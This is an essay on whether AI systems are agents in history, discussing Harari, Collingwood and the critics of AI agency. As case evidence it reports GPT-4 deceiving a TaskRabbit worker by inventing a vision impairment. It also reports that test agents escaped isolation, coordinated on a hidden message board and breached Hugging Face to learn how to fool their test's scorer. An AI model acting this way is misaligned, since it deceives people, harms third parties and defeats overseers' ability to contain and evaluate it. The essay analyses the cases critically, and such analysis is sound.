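The result has been checked, but Lean can guarantee only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. People have to judge whether that statement is the one they cared about and whether the argument contains anything new. Most published mathematics also applies known methods to slightly new problems, so the proof can still count as a new idea despite Tao's reservation, though a less impressive one than "solved an Erdős problem" suggests.

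Companies' claims need more caution. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, a set of ten research questions whose answers they had found but not yet released. OpenAI said that one of its models had probably answered six correctly, then withdrew one of the six after outside mathematicians examined it. OpenAI's staff had also helped the model, for example by suggesting that it retry some approaches. The other five answers would still be impressive if correct, but OpenAI had also thought the withdrawn one was probably correct.

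The claims have since become much larger. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released to the public. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company acknowledged that results without one could contain errors. The computer-checked manuscripts are much stronger evidence than the rest. Mathematicians will need more time to determine which manuscripts contain new ideas and which apply old ones very thoroughly.

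People chose the questions in both the Erdős case and *First Proof*. But a mathematician can still have an idea by herself when working on a problem her supervisor gave her, so Harari's claim about AI creating ideas requires less independence than his claim about AI deciding its own use.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let an outside group called ARC Evals test whether the model could get things done in the world. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Cox's Vice report quotes a description of the test that begins "The model messages a TaskRabbit worker". Harari retells the episode in *Nexus*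 and stresses that no human had programmed GPT-4 to lie.

The testers' transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much they did. They told the model in the prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a debit card with $250 on it and a false name, Mary Brown. The model could not operate a web browser, so a researcher followed its instructions to type and click, and described the screen to it in text.

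The model wrote the advertisement, offered $20, chose a worker from the list and answered his questions. He opened the account, but the model encountered another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It proposed delegating the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at it. The researcher deleted this step and wrote a new one, pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then asked the worker for help.

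Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in 2023 that people had helped GPT-4 far more than the popular story suggested and had come up with the idea of using TaskRabbit. The blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories* raises the question of how an AI that couldn't handle a CAPTCHA had managed a payment system. People had provided the bank card and were doing the clicking. ARC Evals says it allowed such help because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of models at the time.

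Mitchell's criticism refutes the story that a machine hit an obstacle and had the idea of hiring a person, but it does less damage to Harari's point about the lie. When the worker asked his question, with a laughing emoji, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should "make up an excuse". It then invented the vision impairment, which was a good excuse because it explained why somebody would need help with pictures. The transcript shows no human edit at that point, and no person specified the excuse.

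Even so, the testers had already started the pretence by naming the customer Mary Brown. They had also given the model the broad goal of surviving and spreading without human help, and secrecy is useful for that. ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of its prompts, so outsiders can't rule out that they encouraged the model to hide that it was an AI. The testers may not have foreseen this particular excuse, but they were looking for roughly this kind of behaviour.

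The lie therefore served a goal that people had given the model. The model seems to have added the smaller goal of passing for human as a step towards it, much as a chess program tries to capture a bishop in order to win the game. The model gave the worker five stars and a ten per cent tip, but the scheme failed because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model came to enter his last solution.

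### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents went much further without this kind of help from people. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. On 8 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. It meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another, but some of them found a way to leave messages that others could read and a way onto the internet. By 11 July a large group was breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

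OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done, two from METR (formerly ARC Evals) and one from Redwood Research, which also works on AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. That is a small fraction of the agents OpenAI had launched, but joining was normal among those that found the board. Of 533 agents active there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

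OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". OpenAI may have an interest in saying this, since the attack was launched from its own computers, but METR's account of the instructions supports it. Each agent was told to use one specific weakness in one program, and warned that any other approach would fail the test. The instructions therefore ruled out the attack, whereas DeepMind's staff had only left move 37 unspecified.

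OpenAI's staff apparently didn't foresee an attack on Hugging Face, and they didn't connect their own agents with it until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. But they had seen similar behaviour. An agent left the first such message for others on 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. By 4 July, the agents' activity had disabled part of the company's internal infrastructure. Staff repaired it and resumed testing without understanding what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs that the company missed. The case is closer to the thermostat above the fireplace than to move 37, because people who had put together what they already knew might have foreseen it.

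The agents' aim was unclear at first. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. A month later, METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. In METR's account, many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents working on them soon found a shortcut to the code that was supposed to prove success. But they had read a published description of the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code.

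Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, so most had both motives. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and the solutions or records for about 30. The belief behind this effort was false, since OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had got its code. The company says the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

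The investigators inferred these motives from the reasoning that the models write out before they act. There was too much for them to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR warns that these assistants made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. It did not have time to check the sorting of motives in detail. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. I would therefore treat "about 60" as a rough figure.

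The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted the problem, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and another, when asked, vetoed a plan for the group to email a real researcher for access to a dataset. Harari's comparison with soldiers under broad orders doesn't quite fit, because these agents were given a specific task and told to stay within it, but went outside it to find out how they would be graded.

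The agents using the message board also came up with simple ideas. When the board became too crowded to read easily, one agent reasoned that there was no convention for private replies and that it could introduce one. It made itself a mailbox and told the others how to use it. METR found that a different agent had made a mailbox about five hours earlier, but nobody ever left a message in it. METR believes the two agents came up with the idea separately. Other agents then copied the later version. Mailboxes are an old human invention, and the models had surely read about them, but no person suggested using them here.

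People's choices still shaped what happened. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The company had also left out safeguards it uses in its public products. In later experiments, it found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The same model therefore behaves very differently depending on how people set it up, though this doesn't mean that somebody directed the attack.

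Most of the attack served an aim that people had supplied, which was to get a passing score. OpenAI found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced it. Some of what the agents did is harder to explain this way. No person had asked any of them to help the group, but they shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some ended their own attempts so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

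This is the best evidence in any of these cases for an aim that no person gave, but it has a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI trains some of its agents to work in teams, and it believes the forbidden communication began as a spillover from that training. If so, the agents learned the underlying behaviour from people, even though nobody gave them this particular aim. Many of the agents that gave up their own attempts had also concluded that they were going to fail anyway, so they had little to lose.

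## The view that AI is only a tool

OpenAI's staff trained the models that attacked Hugging Face, wrote their tasks and restarted the test after the agents had disabled part of the company's own infrastructure. The instrumental view holds that AI is only a tool and that all the agency involved belongs to people, so nothing the agents did counts as an action. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that a model's outputs reflect no intent, knowledge or agency of its own and simply result from human processes and decisions.

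People hold this view for different reasons. Some argue that a machine has no purposes except the ones people give it. Others see AI as similar to earlier technologies such as printing and electricity, which changed the world without acting in it. Still others think that calling AI an agent excuses the companies that make it. A reply to one of these arguments may not answer the others.

### Purposes come from people

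In August 2025, Margaryan replied to an interview on The Daily Show in which Harari said that AI is an agent and could take power away from us. She describes three ways of framing AI. People who see it as a competitor expect machines to displace humans, and she counts Harari among them. People who see it as a collaborator talk of human-AI teams in which both partners have agency. Margaryan sees AI as a tool that people use to achieve their own goals.

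She challenges the competitor framing by citing the philosopher and psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs, who holds that the agency individuals lose goes to the people who design and control the machines. She also quotes critics of the collaborator framing, who say that genuine collaborators must be capable of comparable intentional action or responsibility and that current AI systems are not.

Both points could be right even if AI systems act. A firm that replaces its clerks with a cheaper office abroad also shifts power to its managers, yet the new clerks act just as much as the old ones did. An agent also does not have to be anyone's equal. Competitor, collaborator and tool describe how something relates to people, and an agent can be all three to the same person. In one week, a trainee in a law firm may apply for a partner's job, help prepare her case and fetch her files.

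The case against Harari depends on Margaryan's definition of an agent. She lists four marks, "forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity", but doesn't explain them. They match the four that the psychologist Albert Bandura explained in *Social Cognitive Theory: An Agentic Perspective* (2001).

Intentionality, in his sense, means forming an intention and some plan for carrying it out. A woman has it if she means to run a marathon in April and has marked her training runs on a calendar. AI agents also write plans and follow them through many steps. In the breach, the agents formed workstreams and divided the labour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. It is disputed whether a written plan is an intention or only the kind of text that people with intentions write.

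Forethought means imagining the likely results of one's actions and being guided and motivated by them. The runner gets up at six in January because she can imagine the finish. AlphaGo compared lines of play many moves ahead, and the agents in the breach prepared for a check on their methods that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. AI systems clearly predict outcomes, but Bandura thought that imagined outcomes also motivate people, and nobody has shown that they motivate AI systems in the same way.

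Self-reactiveness means comparing one's conduct with one's standards and correcting it, which people do partly by feeling pleased or dissatisfied with themselves. AI agents that write software run the code, read the error messages and try again, so they at least correct their work. They are less reliable with other standards. During the breach, a few agents refused to take part, while another wrote that the attack lay outside its task and went ahead because its peers were doing it. A person might have done the same. Bandura studied how people excuse themselves from their own standards, and one method he identified was spreading responsibility over a group. The models learned to write from human text, which contains many such excuses, so the resemblance may be superficial.

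Self-reflexivity means thinking about one's own thinking, judging what one is capable of, and asking whether one's pursuits are worthwhile. Bandura considered it the most distinctively human of the four, and it is the one for which the evidence in AI is weakest. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. People also give false accounts of their reasoning, but the model's account seems to have come from what people write about addition, not from observing its own computation. However, many agents in the breach concluded that they would fail their tasks, which is a judgement about ability, and many of those tasks were in fact impossible.

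Margaryan wrote that machines are *currently* not capable of these things, which makes hers a factual claim about machines at the time she wrote. The agents of 2026 show the outward signs of planning and forethought much more plainly than most products did in August 2025. She could reply that outward signs aren't enough. But then we couldn't tell from machines' behavior whether they have the four marks, and she would need to explain how else we could tell.

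The list is also demanding, because Bandura was describing human agency. A baby can reach for a rattle without reflecting on whether it is worth pursuing. If AI systems fail Bandura's tests, they aren't agents in the way that adult humans are, but Harari, who thinks they feel nothing, never said they were.

Margaryan's other claim, that the purposes AI serves are human, doesn't depend on the list. She quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting the goals, forming the hypotheses, choosing the criteria and judging the results while computers did the routine work. The agents in the breach formed their own hypotheses about the scorer, so machines have taken over some of the jobs that Licklider reserved for people. But people had still set the goal, which is the job that matters on the instrumental view.

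However, the origin of a purpose doesn't settle who acts on it. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess who assembles a human embryo atom by atom so that the man it grows into, Ernie, will do one particular thing thirty years later. Philosophers disagree about whether Ernie is free or to blame, but hardly anyone doubts that he does it. The story shows that someone designed for a purpose can still act. It doesn't show that a designed machine acts, because Mele stipulates that Ernie is an ordinary, self-controlled man.

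A defender of the instrumental view can answer that Ernie adopts the purpose as his own. He could reconsider it or come to hate it, and an employee who dislikes her employer's purposes can resign. On this reply, AI systems are tools because they want nothing for themselves. That may well be true, but it concerns whose aims they serve, and a thing can act while serving someone else's aims.

### Continuity with earlier technology

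The argument from history does not need a definition of agency. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which were "normal" technologies even though they transformed societies. They offer this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They write that AI is a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and that remaining in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

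Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades because they separate the invention of new AI methods from the making of useful products and from the decision by people and firms to adopt them. Each step can happen only so fast. A laboratory might devise a better way to read X-rays in a few months, but a hospital still has to buy it, test it, train its doctors and decide who signs the report. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

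Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea of AI as an agent "in determining its future". This is narrower than denying that AI is an agent at all. Horses act, even though breeders determine the future of horse breeding. The slow spread of AI doesn't show what AI is, either. Many centuries passed between the first tame horses and the stirrup, but horses could act the whole time. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the speed of change and who directs it, and Harari could still be right that AI systems make decisions.

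In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, who come from political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, call the whole debate about large models as intelligent agents misconceived. In their view, a large model, such as a language model, belongs with writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have learned, and with markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise information so that millions of strangers can coordinate. On this view, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. They suggest that people find systems of this size hard to think about and so imagine a character inside them, which makes chatbots the successors to fictional characters such as Hercules, Anansi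 and Peter Rabbit.

This is a problem for Harari, who divides a network into members, which decide and create, and connections, which pass things on. The price of wheat fits neither description. It compresses what many farmers, millers and bakers know into one number that none of them chose, and people who know nothing about the harvest can act on it. If a language model is like a price, it can transform information in new and useful ways without deciding anything.

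The usual complaint about Farrell is that he dismisses the possibility of artificial general intelligence arriving soon. The LessWrong post *AI as a social technology by Henry Farell*, written after a talk he gave in Oxford, calls this the biggest weakness in his position. The 2025 paper does allow that artificial agents are possible one day, since human brains already do what such agents would have to do. A harder objection to answer concerns systems that already exist. Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and then design new goals. They contrast large models with "more agentive systems" such as some robots. But engineers now put large models inside systems that act. An AI agent runs a command, reads the output and changes its next step. The agents in the breach acted on another company's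 computers, formed a theory about the scorer and looked for evidence about it. They also looked for a way round a firewall, which prices do not do. Of the four abilities in the paper, only the design of new goals is still seriously in doubt for such systems, and the comparison with a library catalogue suits a model that answers questions better than it suits an AI agent at work.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi restated the view in *AI as social technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and they describe a language model as a statistical summary of a vast body of text that engineers have processed further so that it can do more complex tasks. They add that training optimises the model's numbers, but the finished model doesn't optimise anything. These points count against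 the idea that a machine has drives of its own. They count less against Harari's weaker claim, because they describe what a model consists of and how engineers produce it, and a system's behaviour can differ a good deal from what its components would suggest. The comparison with bureaucracies also gives the view less support than it seems to, because a tax office makes decisions every day and it is an open question whether only its officials make them.

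Farrell and Shalizi wrote two months before the breach. Narayanan (2026) published *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he had given in Seoul, on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In it he defended his view, saying that the framework would hold unless some discontinuity intervened, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. He also said that by "normal" he and Kapoor had never meant that AI was like a hammer or a toothbrush.

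In September, their newsletter responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. The essay partly agrees with the security experts who blame OpenAI's carelessness, and holds that known methods of control would have prevented the breach. But it also describes the control of AI agents as an unsolved problem, and says that people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment in new methods, usable tools and changes to how companies work. In 2025, *AI as Normal Technology* had held that control required no technical breakthroughs. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since steady research may be enough, but the later essay makes control depend on continued effort, while the earlier one treated it as more or less assured.

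Losing control of a thing doesn't show that it is an agent, since drivers also lose control of cars on ice. But AI agents are hard to contain partly because they keep trying other routes when one is closed, which a skidding car doesn't do. Nothing in the history of electricity resembles this, so on this point the argument from continuity is weaker than it was in 2025.

### Who answers for what AI does

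The remaining argument starts from responsibility. The philosopher Deborah Johnson developed it in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She set out five conditions for moral agency and argued that the behaviour of computer systems meets four of them but fails the fifth, because the systems don't *intend* to act. Johnson still distinguished computers from rocks and rivers. A program that rejects every form that arrives after midnight, for example, carries out somebody's decision about lateness, even when that person is absent. When someone acts with a computer, she argued, the designer, the machine and the user all contribute to the action, and moral judgement should cover all of them.

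The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was blunter in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she meant servants that people own. She argued that people determine a robot's goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding how it will learn, and that if we treat it as a person we will put responsibility in the wrong place. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for many kinds of automation, and that it encourages people to see understanding and agency where there is none. They recommend asking who is automating what, and why.

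Some writers have applied this argument to the breach. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for retelling the breach as the rise and fall of a civilisation. He described agents that felt frustration and sacrificed themselves, and likened one to Alexander the Great. Olson says this language distracts from the people at OpenAI, who had warning signs and failed to act on them. Nguyen and colleagues make the same complaint about the word "rogue". On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity in its research environment. Staff traced this to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an investigator who begins by asking why the models misbehaved may never find that advice, and will have helped the company defend itself.

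This is sound guidance for investigators. But the same article lists inquiries into the incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, at a time when newspapers were calling the agents rogue almost daily. The word "rogue" hasn't prevented investigations of OpenAI, though it could still affect their conclusions.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that responsibility can disappear even if nobody calls the machine an agent. We can fairly hold someone responsible for an outcome, he reasoned, only if they had enough knowledge and control to have changed it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine has that control, and so does an operator who follows the manual. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither of them can predict. In his view, neither can then be fairly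 blamed for what it does, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that our traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

The responsibility gap opens because people cannot predict what the machine will do, so refusing to call it an agent does not close the gap. In most cases, though, people can be held responsible for an earlier choice. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden can't predict whom it will bite, but he is responsible for keeping it. Johnson made a similar reply to Matthias in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), arguing that whether a gap opens depends on what people accept, since they can refuse to use machines for which nobody will answer. OpenAI's staff could not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face in detail, but by early July they knew enough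 to stop the test, which is enough to make them responsible.

Matthias's critics would face a harder case if a company had tested its system thoroughly, seen no warning and taken every precaution known at the time, yet the system still caused harm. Perhaps nobody would be to blame, as with some accidents. Society could still decide that the company should bear the cost without blaming it.

Treating AI as an agent doesn't have to make its makers less responsible, as some fear. We don't assume anywhere else that one party's agency reduces another's responsibility. If a haulage company pays its drivers to skip their rest breaks and one of them falls asleep at the wheel, we blame the company as well as the driver. The company couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that drivers are agents, because blaming one party doesn't require blaming another less. An AI system can't be ashamed or pay a fine,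 so if it acts without being a moral agent, as a dog does, all the responsibility stays with people. The newsletter's essay on the incidents accepts both AI agency and human responsibility when it says that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

Agency matters more for deciding what people are responsible for. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut the exhaust fumes while a test was running. Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio discuss the case in *AI, Agency and Responsibility* (2019). Engineers wrote the software to cheat, so the fraud was theirs and the cars were only instruments. OpenAI's agents also tried to cheat a test, but nobody at OpenAI had decided that they should, or had picked Hugging Face as a target. The company is responsible for running the test without proper safeguards, which is a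 different failing from planning a break-in. The carelessness is serious enough that Nguyen and colleagues don't need to erase this difference, as they do when they describe the outputs as simply the result of human decisions.

### Can a tool be an agent?

Aristotle thought that some tools were alive. In the *Politics* he says that a ship's pilot uses the rudder as a lifeless tool and the lookout at the bow as a living one. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he calls the slave a living tool and the tool a lifeless slave. He adds that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a human being. Although Aristotle defended slavery, he saw that a man could be a tool in the sense that another person used him as one, and still be a human being.

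Aristotle also believed that some people were slaves by nature because they lacked the capacity to deliberate. Athenians already had evidence against this view. In 413 BC, after a Spartan army had fortified a position in Athenian territory, more than 20,000 slaves ran away, by the historian Thucydides' estimate. They had weighed the risks and decided to escape. Their masters had used them as tools for years without making them any less able to act, and slavery is wrong precisely because it uses agents in this way.

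A hired soldier is a milder case, since he agreed to the arrangement and is paid. His employer decides which war he fights in, but he decides when to take cover. A guide dog is closer to today's AI agents because it doesn't choose the errand. Its handler may want to go to the post office, and the dog doesn't know what a post office is for. But it steers round a ladder that the handler can't see, and trainers teach it to disobey an order to cross when a car is coming. The handler relies on the dog because it can perceive and act, and would get much less help from a harness that obeyed every order.

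On this evidence, whether something is a tool depends on whether somebody uses it for a purpose, so an agent can be a tool just as a hammer can. Kant assumes the same in his rule against treating people *merely* as means, which would be pointless if someone who served as a means couldn't also be something else. Nearly every AI system in use is therefore a tool, but this doesn't contradict the claim that these systems act. To show that a system is only a tool, one has to examine the system itself.

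Someone could define a "tool" as a thing without agency, so that slaves, soldiers and guide dogs were never really tools. But they would then have to show that AI lacks agency before calling it a tool, so the word could not support their conclusion. Harari's "agents, not tools" has the same weakness, because on this definition he would have to show that AI has agency before denying that it is a tool.

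### Building AI as a tool

Many people who call AI a tool are proposing how it should be built, not describing what it is. Margaryan cites the classicist Josiah Ober and the philosopher John Tasioulas, who drew on Aristotle for a 2024 paper on the ethics of AI. They argue that developers should make AI systems as intelligent tools that help human beings to flourish, and not as proxies for human agency. Someone can agree with that and still think that some existing systems are proxies for human agency. The advice only makes sense if developers could also build such proxies.

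Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a related proposal in August 2025 in the essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He was mainly worried about systems that *seem* conscious. He thought developers could build one within two or three years from existing technology, by combining features such as a long memory, an empathetic personality, claims to have experiences, a drive of its own and the freedom to set and pursue goals. He wrote that such a system would not arise by accident and that the industry should choose not to build one. He had framed AI differently about a year earlier, when he told a TED audience that it was best understood as something like a new digital species.

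The products Suleyman sells include AI agents that plan and carry out work for their users, and his proposal allows them. He wants machines that do a great deal for people without being presented as persons. Such a machine might be both a tool and an agent, like the guide dog. Margaryan goes further and objects to the idea of machine agency itself.

How far developers will follow either proposal depends partly on money. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Unger and Narayanan argue that AI, like any technology, can develop in several directions, and that the industry does too much research on replacing human workers and too little on systems that work with them. They blame economic incentives and the habits of computer science as a field. Designing for collaboration, they say, raises technical problems that most developers ignore or don't recognise. Developers' choices can make a large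 difference. After the breach, OpenAI found that the same model attacked infrastructure far less often when it ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software.

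## What it takes to be an agent in history

An AI agent can be somebody's tool and still act, as a guide dog does. It might still not be an agent in history, because historians can explain events without mentioning most of what people and animals do. Harari says that the members of an information network make history, but he doesn't say how to tell what makes history from what merely affects it. Historians have argued about this for most of a century, usually with reference to emperors, slaves, horses or mosquitoes. Some look for reasons that a historian can think through again. Social historians have looked for people pursuing purposes in conditions they didn't choose, and a more recent school counts anything that makes a difference to what happens as an agent.

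### Caesar at the Rubicon

The strictest of these standards comes from the Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943). In *The Idea of History* (1946), he distinguished the outside of an event, which is whatever we can describe as bodies and their movements, from its inside, which is the thought. In January 49 BC, for example, Julius Caesar and some armed men crossed the Rubicon, a river in northern Italy. The crossing is the outside of the event. The inside is Caesar's decision to defy the Roman law that forbade a general to bring his army across that river. For Collingwood, an action has both an outside and an inside, whereas a landslide has only an outside. An agent in history is therefore anyone or anything whose thought a historian can discover in what it did.

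Collingwood argues for this by comparing how scientists and historians explain events. A chemist who asks why a piece of litmus paper turned pink wants to know on what kinds of occasion litmus paper turns pink, but a historian who asks why Brutus stabbed Caesar wants to know what Brutus thought that made him decide to do it, which a general rule about stabbings wouldn't tell him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robin George Collingwood* (2006) gives the example of a crowd in Rome that cheers whenever white smoke rises from the Sistine Chapel. An observer could record this at every papal election for centuries and still not understand the cheering until he learned that the smoke announces a new pope.

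To discover a thought, the historian has to think it again for himself. Collingwood's example is an edict in the Theodosian Code, a fifth-century collection of Roman laws. Understanding the edict as a historian takes more than translating the Latin. The historian must picture the situation as the emperor saw it, work out what else the emperor could have done, and see the reasons for choosing this course over the others.

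None of this requires the agent to be human. Collingwood called it a "superstition" that only humans think. He believed that historians keep to human affairs because humans think more than other animals do and act less often on impulse. He excluded much of human life for the same reason. Historians are interested in the customs people have invented around eating, but not in the fact that people eat. The philosopher Giuseppina D'Oro writes in *Human history in the age of the Anthropocene* (2021) that if the Silurians of the television series *Doctor Who* had really built a civilisation before the Egyptians, historians could properly study them. So being an "alien intelligence", as Harari calls AI, wouldn't rule it out. But D'Oro expects historical beings to be able to question their understanding of the world and of themselves, which is much harder than making decisions.

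Critics usually object that Collingwood makes people too rational, when panic and greed have decided many battles and elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that he was distinguishing two ways of explaining the past, by reasons and by laws of nature, and never forbade historians to mention irrational impulses or earthquakes. That is a fair defence, but it means that anything that acts without reasons has to be explained by laws of nature, as an earthquake is.

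### Re-thinking a machine's reasons

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages, along with the reasoning they wrote before acting. A historian could approach this record as Collingwood approaches the edict. An agent that had obtained its code through a shortcut and expected the scorer to detect this could give up, submit the code anyway, or try to find out what the scorer checked. Anyone who considers these options can see why an agent set on passing would go looking for the scorer.

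The agents' belief about the scorer was false, but that wouldn't have troubled Collingwood. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he imagines a man who finds it hard to cross the mountains because he fears the devils in them. The historian may be sure there are no devils, but the man's belief in them is still part of his situation.

An AI agent's written reasoning may be unreliable, but so are most historical sources. Collingwood says that historians criticise their authorities instead of believing them. In his account of the civil war, Caesar claims to be defending his dignity and the rights of the tribunes, and he never mentions crossing the Rubicon. Historians compare his version with what others wrote, and they could likewise compare an AI agent's reasoning with the commands it ran.

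However, we can follow a line of reasoning in something that doesn't think. A student who works through a proof in a geometry textbook re-thinks Euclid's thoughts, though the book has none. Someone reading the agents' logs may likewise be re-thinking the thoughts of the people whose writing went into the training data. *Wherever there is AI there is memory* (Öhman, 2025) suggests something similar, describing AI as a window through which the past gains agency. This explanation fits the general pattern of the agents' reasoning better than its details, since no earlier writer had thought about this scorer. Caesar also learned how to argue from other people, and we don't attribute his decisions to his teachers.

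Collingwood's readers disagree about what the historian shares with the person he studies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they share the content of the thought, so the historian needs no telepathy. The logs easily pass that test, but so does the textbook. *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History* (Robson, 2024) explores Collingwood's stranger claim that the historian can revive the same *act* of thinking. That requires somebody to have performed the act originally, and it is unclear whether anybody did when the model produced its text.

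Talk of an AI agent's reasons is only a figure of speech unless those reasons produce its behaviour. Engineers can test this, as nobody can with Caesar, by changing a sentence in the agent's written reasoning and running it again to see whether it does something else. Attributing reasons to the agent should also explain things that we couldn't explain as well otherwise. Collingwood set this condition when he considered whether natural events might have thoughts inside them. He wrote that such a hypothesis would deserve attention only if it improved our understanding of nature, and he saw no sign that it did. Attributing reasons to thermostats doesn't improve our understanding of them either. But it does seem to help with the breach, because the agents' interest in the scorer explains why they chose Hugging Face and not, say, a bank, which nobody could have worked out from the billions of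 numbers in the model.

The agents probably don't meet a further requirement, which is that they choose their ends by reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Collingwood, who described the deeds that history studies as those of reasonable agents pursuing "ends determined by their reason". The agents reasoned about how to pass the test, but nothing suggests that they reasoned their way to wanting to pass it. A soldier also takes orders from somebody else, but he usually has reasons for obeying them, and a historian can ask what those reasons were.

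### People who did not choose their conditions

Collingwood's favourite examples are rulers and philosophers, who left laws and books behind. From the 1960s, many social historians wanted to write about labourers, peasants and slaves, who had left far fewer documents and had often been treated as background by earlier historians. They used "agency" to mean what such people did for their own purposes, under conditions that others had imposed. An enslaved woman who works slowly so that a sick friend can keep up has agency in this sense, even though she can't leave the plantation and nobody recorded her reasons. A history of slavery that leaves out what enslaved people did easily becomes a history of slaveholders. Herbert Gutman, a historian of American labour and slavery, adapted a phrase from Jean-Paul Sartre to describe the historian's task as finding out what people do with what has been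 done to them.

Walter Johnson, a historian of American slavery, criticised this way of writing in *On Agency* (2003). He accepted that enslaved people acted, but objected that historians generally took "agency" to mean self-directed action, with an emphasis on independence and choice. That idea came from nineteenth-century liberals, who had defined the free individual in deliberate contrast to slavery. Historians were therefore judging enslaved people, who had almost no choices, by how much they chose. They also tended to treat every act as resistance, although a slave who betrayed a planned revolt was also acting. And they used the word for both breaking a tool and leading a rebellion, as Nat Turner did in Virginia in 1831, without explaining how one might grow into the other. Johnson preferred Marx's remark that people make their own history, but in circumstances inherited from the past.

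The historian Priya Satia replies in "The Forgotten Dreams of History-from-Below" (2023) that these criticisms fit later uses of "agency" better than the original idea, which came out of the era of decolonisation. Johnson had conceded something similar. He thought writing about slaves as agents had been a serious political act during the struggle for civil rights, but that by 2003 it mostly made historians feel better about themselves.

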